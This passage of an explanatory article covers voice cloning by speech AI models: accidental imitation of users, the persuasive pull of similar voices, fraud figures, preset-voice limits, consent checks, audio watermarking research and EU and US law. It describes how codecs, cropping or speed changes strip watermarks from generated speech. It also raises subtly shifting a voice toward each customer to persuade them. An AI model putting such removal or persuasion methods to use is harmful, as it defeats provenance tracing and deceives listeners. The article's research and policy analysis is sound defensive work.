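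A slip also shows that the model can copy a voice nobody selected. OpenAI's example of deliberate misuse was a user who uploads a clip of someone and asks GPT-4o to speak in that person's voice. OpenAI considered the risks very similar to those of Voice Engine, its speech synthesiser. If a model sometimes imitates whoever is talking to it, a user could play a recording of someone else into the microphone and hope for a slip. This would work poorly for fraud, because the user couldn't choose when the slip happens or what the model says. But a preset list only removes the option to request a voice, and the model can still copy one.

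### Would people trust an assistant that sounds like them?

A voice similar to the user's could also do harm without alarming anyone, if it made the assistant more persuasive. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher, led a study of this effect, which the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026) describes. Her team measured similarity in timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices even at the same pitch and volume. The study had three parts:

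- **Television pitches:** The team analysed more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money, and compared each entrepreneur's voice with the investors' voices. The total probably counts each pairing of an entrepreneur with an investor, because the show has had far fewer pitches than that.
- **Crowdfunding:** For more than 2,000 Kickstarter campaigns, the team had no recordings of the contributors, so it measured how close each entrepreneur's voice was to an average voice.
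- **Experiments:** In four experiments, participants listened to advertisements in voices that were more or less similar to familiar ones or their own.

Similar voices were more persuasive in both the pitches and the experiments. In the Kickstarter data, voices closer to the average were associated with hundreds of dollars more per contributor. The university gives no other effect sizes. In an interview for Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), Hyun said that timbre still mattered after the team controlled for gender and pitch. But the pitch and Kickstarter data were observational, so differences in accent or background could explain part of those results.

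An independent study by Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Participants recorded their own voices, and the researchers used speaker embeddings to select 100 speakers of the same gender, whose voices ranged from very different from the participant's to similar. The participants then heard up to five seconds of each speaker and rated how likable and trustworthy the speaker sounded. The analysis covered 93 participants.

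For the typical participant, similarity to their own voice had a rank correlation of 0.15 with likability and 0.16 with trustworthiness. Squaring these correlations shows that similarity accounts for only 2% to 3% of the variation in how one person ranked the speakers. The paper reports that its statistical models explained 19% of the variance, but that figure includes differences between participants, some of whom gave everyone higher ratings.

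The effect grew stronger as the voices became more alike. On what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, the fitted curve for trustworthiness is

trust = 0.50 + 0.06*s* + 0.31*s*²,

where *s* is speaker similarity. Raising *s* from 0 to 0.5 increases the predicted rating from 0.50 to about 0.61. It would be a mistake to extend the curve to a perfect copy, because all the voices belonged to other people. Hyun's AI voices were not exact copies of the participants' voices either, and she expects that a very close copy could sound creepy.

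The two studies have conflicting results on average voices. Jaggy and colleagues found that averageness had no effect on likability and almost none on trust, so something other than familiarity may explain the Kickstarter result.

Neither study tested a conversation with an assistant. Hyun told Nautilus that similarity matters most when people have no other way to judge what they hear, but someone who has used an assistant for months has plenty of other evidence. A sudden, complete imitation would probably put users on their guard. A partial shift towards the user's voice might be a greater concern, because the user may not notice it and an output voice classifier is more likely to miss it. A developer could also do this on purpose by adjusting the assigned voice slightly for each customer.

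### How much fraud involves a cloned voice?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) put total losses from impostor scams at $3.5 billion for 2025. Reports about voice cloning often cite this total, but it covers scams by text, email, social media and search results as well as by phone. Reports of government impostors rose by 40% that year, and the FTC (2026) attributes the rise partly to fake texts about unpaid road tolls, which don't require a cloned voice.

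The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first kept a separate count of complaints that mention AI for 2025. It counted 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all the losses reported to it. The table combines details from PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026).

| Type of fraud | Losses in complaints that mention AI | How criminals use copied or altered voices |
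|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | Fake endorsements by celebrities and executives |
| Business payment fraud | $30 million | Calls from a supposed boss that back up a fake email |
| Romance and confidence scams | $19 million | Mostly written messages, but some calls |
| Job applications | Almost $13 million | Disguised voices in online interviews |
| Distress scams | More than $5 million | Calls from a supposed relative in an emergency |

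Distress scams are the clearest use of voice cloning, but they make up only about 0.6% of the AI-related losses. Most of the losses came from investment fraud, where a fake endorsement may combine video, text and a voice, so we can't tell from the table how much money people lost because of a voice.

The figures could be too low or too high. The FBI applies the AI label only if the victim mentions AI, so it misses clones that nobody recognised. Victims may also assume that a scammer used AI when a stranger's voice on a bad line was enough to fool them. Criminals staged fake kidnappings by phone before voice cloning was available.

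The harm done by copied voices is hard to establish, as a case from May 2026 shows. Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* that a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro in California, claimed a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400, while her daughter was at work. The article treats the voice as a clone but doesn't explain how anyone confirmed that.

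Arshad also cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimates that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. Of the scams that people described, 12% involved AI or a deepfake. The survey's estimate of total losses is more than three times the FBI's, which suggests that many victims never report to the FBI. In 2024, criminals used deepfakes of a company's finance chief and other colleagues on a video call to trick a worker in Hong Kong into paying about $25.6 million, far more than the FBI's entire total for distress scams.

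### What a preset list prevents

In Del Mastro's case, the caller played a short recording and then took over himself. A recording can't answer questions, so he had to stop the mother from talking to her supposed daughter. A speech-output model with a cloned voice could hold that conversation, respond in a fraction of a second and cry when asked about the kidnappers. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's voice mode, it allowed only preset voices, which kept a capable tool of this kind away from ordinary users.

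The restriction also works before any harm occurs, whereas the police usually get involved after the victim has lost money. It doesn't require the company to guess a customer's intentions.

The main argument against preset voices is that determined criminals can use other tools. Open models such as PersonaPlex and Chroma can already clone voices, and commercial services make it even easier. According to Arshad, Consumer Reports tested six of these services in 2025 and could easily clone voices from public recordings with four: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four only asked users to tick a box stating that they had the right to clone the voice. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had made unauthorised cloning harder.

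This argument is strong against the claim that preset voices reduce fraud overall, but weaker against the restriction itself. Some people would misuse an app they already have but wouldn't set up an open model or pay for another service. A student who wants to embarrass a classmate is more likely to fit that description than an organised gang. No one appears to have measured how many people the extra effort stops.

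### People who want their own voice

Restricting a product to preset voices also affects people with good reasons to clone a voice, especially those who are losing their speech to an illness and want a device that sounds like them. A cloned voice may also be easier to understand than the original. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* reports an advantage of up to 20% in a study by speech researchers Patti Adank and Han Wang, who had expected clones to be harder to understand. According to AIP Publishing, the clones did better in every case, and Adank could not explain why after examining over 100 acoustic measurements.

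However, someone who has lost their speech mostly needs a synthesiser that reads out their own words. An assistant like ChatGPT composes its own answers, so limiting it to preset voices affects this person much less. The restriction matters more when the same model speaks for its user, for example by making a phone call or translating what they say.

A middle course is to allow custom voices but check that the speaker consents, as OpenAI does for approved business customers. The speaker has to read out a set sentence, which blocks the method that Consumer Reports used, because a video from social media is unlikely to contain that sentence. A scammer who could generate the sentence with another cloning tool would gain little from unlocking a second tool, unless it can do more than the first.

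The check is hardest to pass for some of the people who most need a copy of their voice. A person who has lost their speech may have years of recordings but can't read out a new sentence, and someone with slurred speech might not follow the script closely enough. A company could accept other evidence in these cases, such as an identity check over video or a statement from a speech therapist. Reviewing this evidence would take staff time, but such requests would be far less common than ordinary ones.

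### Tracing generated speech with a watermark

A watermark like the inaudible one in GPT-Live's audio doesn't prevent imitation, since a watermarked copy of someone's voice sounds just as much like them. But in the example of the bank's mixed recording, a watermark on "Yes, go ahead" would be good evidence that the customer hadn't said it. This works best with a watermark like AudioSeal's, which marks each part of the audio separately, so it can show which seconds came from the model.

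The watermark has to survive any later processing of the recording. In 2024, Moshi's developers added AudioSeal to the model's speech and got an average detection score of 0.9999 for ten-second clips. They then encoded and decoded the audio with Mimi, Moshi's own codec, which anyone can download and use the same way. The score fell to 0.08, about the same as for speech with no watermark. Mimi discards information that isn't needed to rebuild convincing speech, and that evidently included the watermark.

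One response is to train the watermark to survive codecs. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, trained versions to withstand Mimi, SNAC (another codec), or a random choice of the two. The table shows the percentage of watermarked clips that the detector found at a threshold that also flagged 1% of unwatermarked clips, so a score near 1% is no better than chance.

| Watermark | After Mimi | After SNAC | After two random codecs | After three random codecs |
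|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 1.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Trained with Mimi | 96.7% | 2.3% | 32.7% | 15.9% |
| Trained with SNAC | 45.0% | 96.8% | 44.3% | 24.4% |
| Trained with both | 83.6% | 80.0% | 50.9% | 21.9% |

Training with a codec mostly solves the problem for that codec, but someone who wants to remove the watermark can use a different codec or several in a row.

The other response is to watermark the audio tokens as the model generates them. Moshi's developers tried this too and considered it a failure. The tokens change when the sound is encoded again, and only about 77% of the first codes and 30% of the eighth stayed the same. Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, had more success by marking only the first four codes of each frame, which are more stable, and fine-tuning the codec so that more of them stay the same.

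Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026), in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, found a way to use the changes instead. Their method, Redwing, gives each codebook entry *i* a value *g*(*i*), and a secret key supplies a sign *b*, either +1 or −1, for every code it marks. Before the model draws a code, Redwing changes the entry's score ℓ(*i*), which determines its probability, to

ℓ′(*i*) = ℓ(*i*) + *δ* · *b* · *g*(*i*),

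where *δ* sets the strength of the watermark. When the sign is positive, the model becomes a little more likely to pick entries with high values, and when it is negative, entries with low values. The detector encodes the recording into tokens again and checks whether high and low values follow the key's signs. In speech without the watermark, matches and mismatches roughly cancel out.

Redwing's mark survives when the codec replaces one entry with another because entries that often replace each other get similar values. Suppose the model picks entry 812, which has a value of 1.8, and the codec turns it into entry 1,045. The new entry might have a value of 1.6, so most of the evidence would remain. An older method, KGW, marks speech by favouring a random quarter of the entries, so the replacement would be in the favoured group only by chance.

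After eight passes through Mimi, the detector still found Redwing in 80.7% of Moshi's answers, compared with 8.3% for KGW and at most 7.3% for the method of Jovanović and colleagues. The detection threshold allowed at most 1% false alarms on a separate set of unmarked answers. AudioSeal's detection rate fell to 0.2% after one pass. Redwing lowered an automatic speech quality score from 3.15 to 3.05, about as much as KGW did.

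Redwing's signal grows only with the square root of the number of frames, so it is about twice as strong in a 16-second answer as in a four-second one. Of the 116 answers the detector missed after eight passes, 72 lasted four seconds or less, and a slip into a copied voice may be just as short. Cropping a recording or changing its speed removes most of the watermark, because the detector's frames no longer line up with the model's. Lee and colleagues suggest combining Redwing with a watermark like AudioSeal, which survives cropping, but they haven't tested the combination.

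A false alarm rate of 1% is also too high for searching large collections, because the detector would wrongly flag 10,000 out of every million genuine recordings. Criminals who run an open model can switch off a watermark added during generation, just as they can leave out an output check. Watermarks are more useful for accidental slips, where nobody is trying to remove them.

### What the law requires

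The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark their output in a machine-readable format. This duty, set out in Article 50(2), has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) adds that the Act's transparency duties apply whether or not a system counts as high-risk. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL says breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

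The marking duty applies regardless of intent, so it covers an accidental imitation as well as an answer in the assigned voice, but it doesn't forbid the imitation. Deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system, have a separate duty. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that deployers who create deep fakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deep fake by its resemblance to something real and its false appearance of authenticity, not by the creator's purpose. It is less clear how this would apply to an imitation that the deployer neither wanted nor noticed.

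Other European rules protect a person's voice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of biometric data to uniquely identify a person. Such use usually requires explicit consent or another listed exception. The rule covers an ordinary voice recording only when someone processes it for that purpose. National law can go further. PPC Land mentions a Berlin ruling of August 2025 that established liability for using AI to replicate a voice without permission.

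In the United States, the rules depend more on the state and on what the company or scammer knew. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, including simulations of it. One provision makes a person liable for making someone's voice available to the public while knowing that the speaker hadn't authorised it. Accidental copying in a private conversation would probably meet neither condition. The FTC's Impersonation Rule, also from 2024, covers scammers who pose as government agencies or businesses. It wouldn't cover a scammer who poses only as someone's daughter, although ordinary fraud laws would.

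Illinois's stricter Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to inform people and get a written release before collecting their voiceprints. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional one, so a company can be liable without meaning any harm. The Act, passed in 2008, doesn't mention the hidden states of a speech model. But a developer who computed a speaker embedding for every user to stop the model from imitating them could well be collecting voiceprints, which would require their written permission first.
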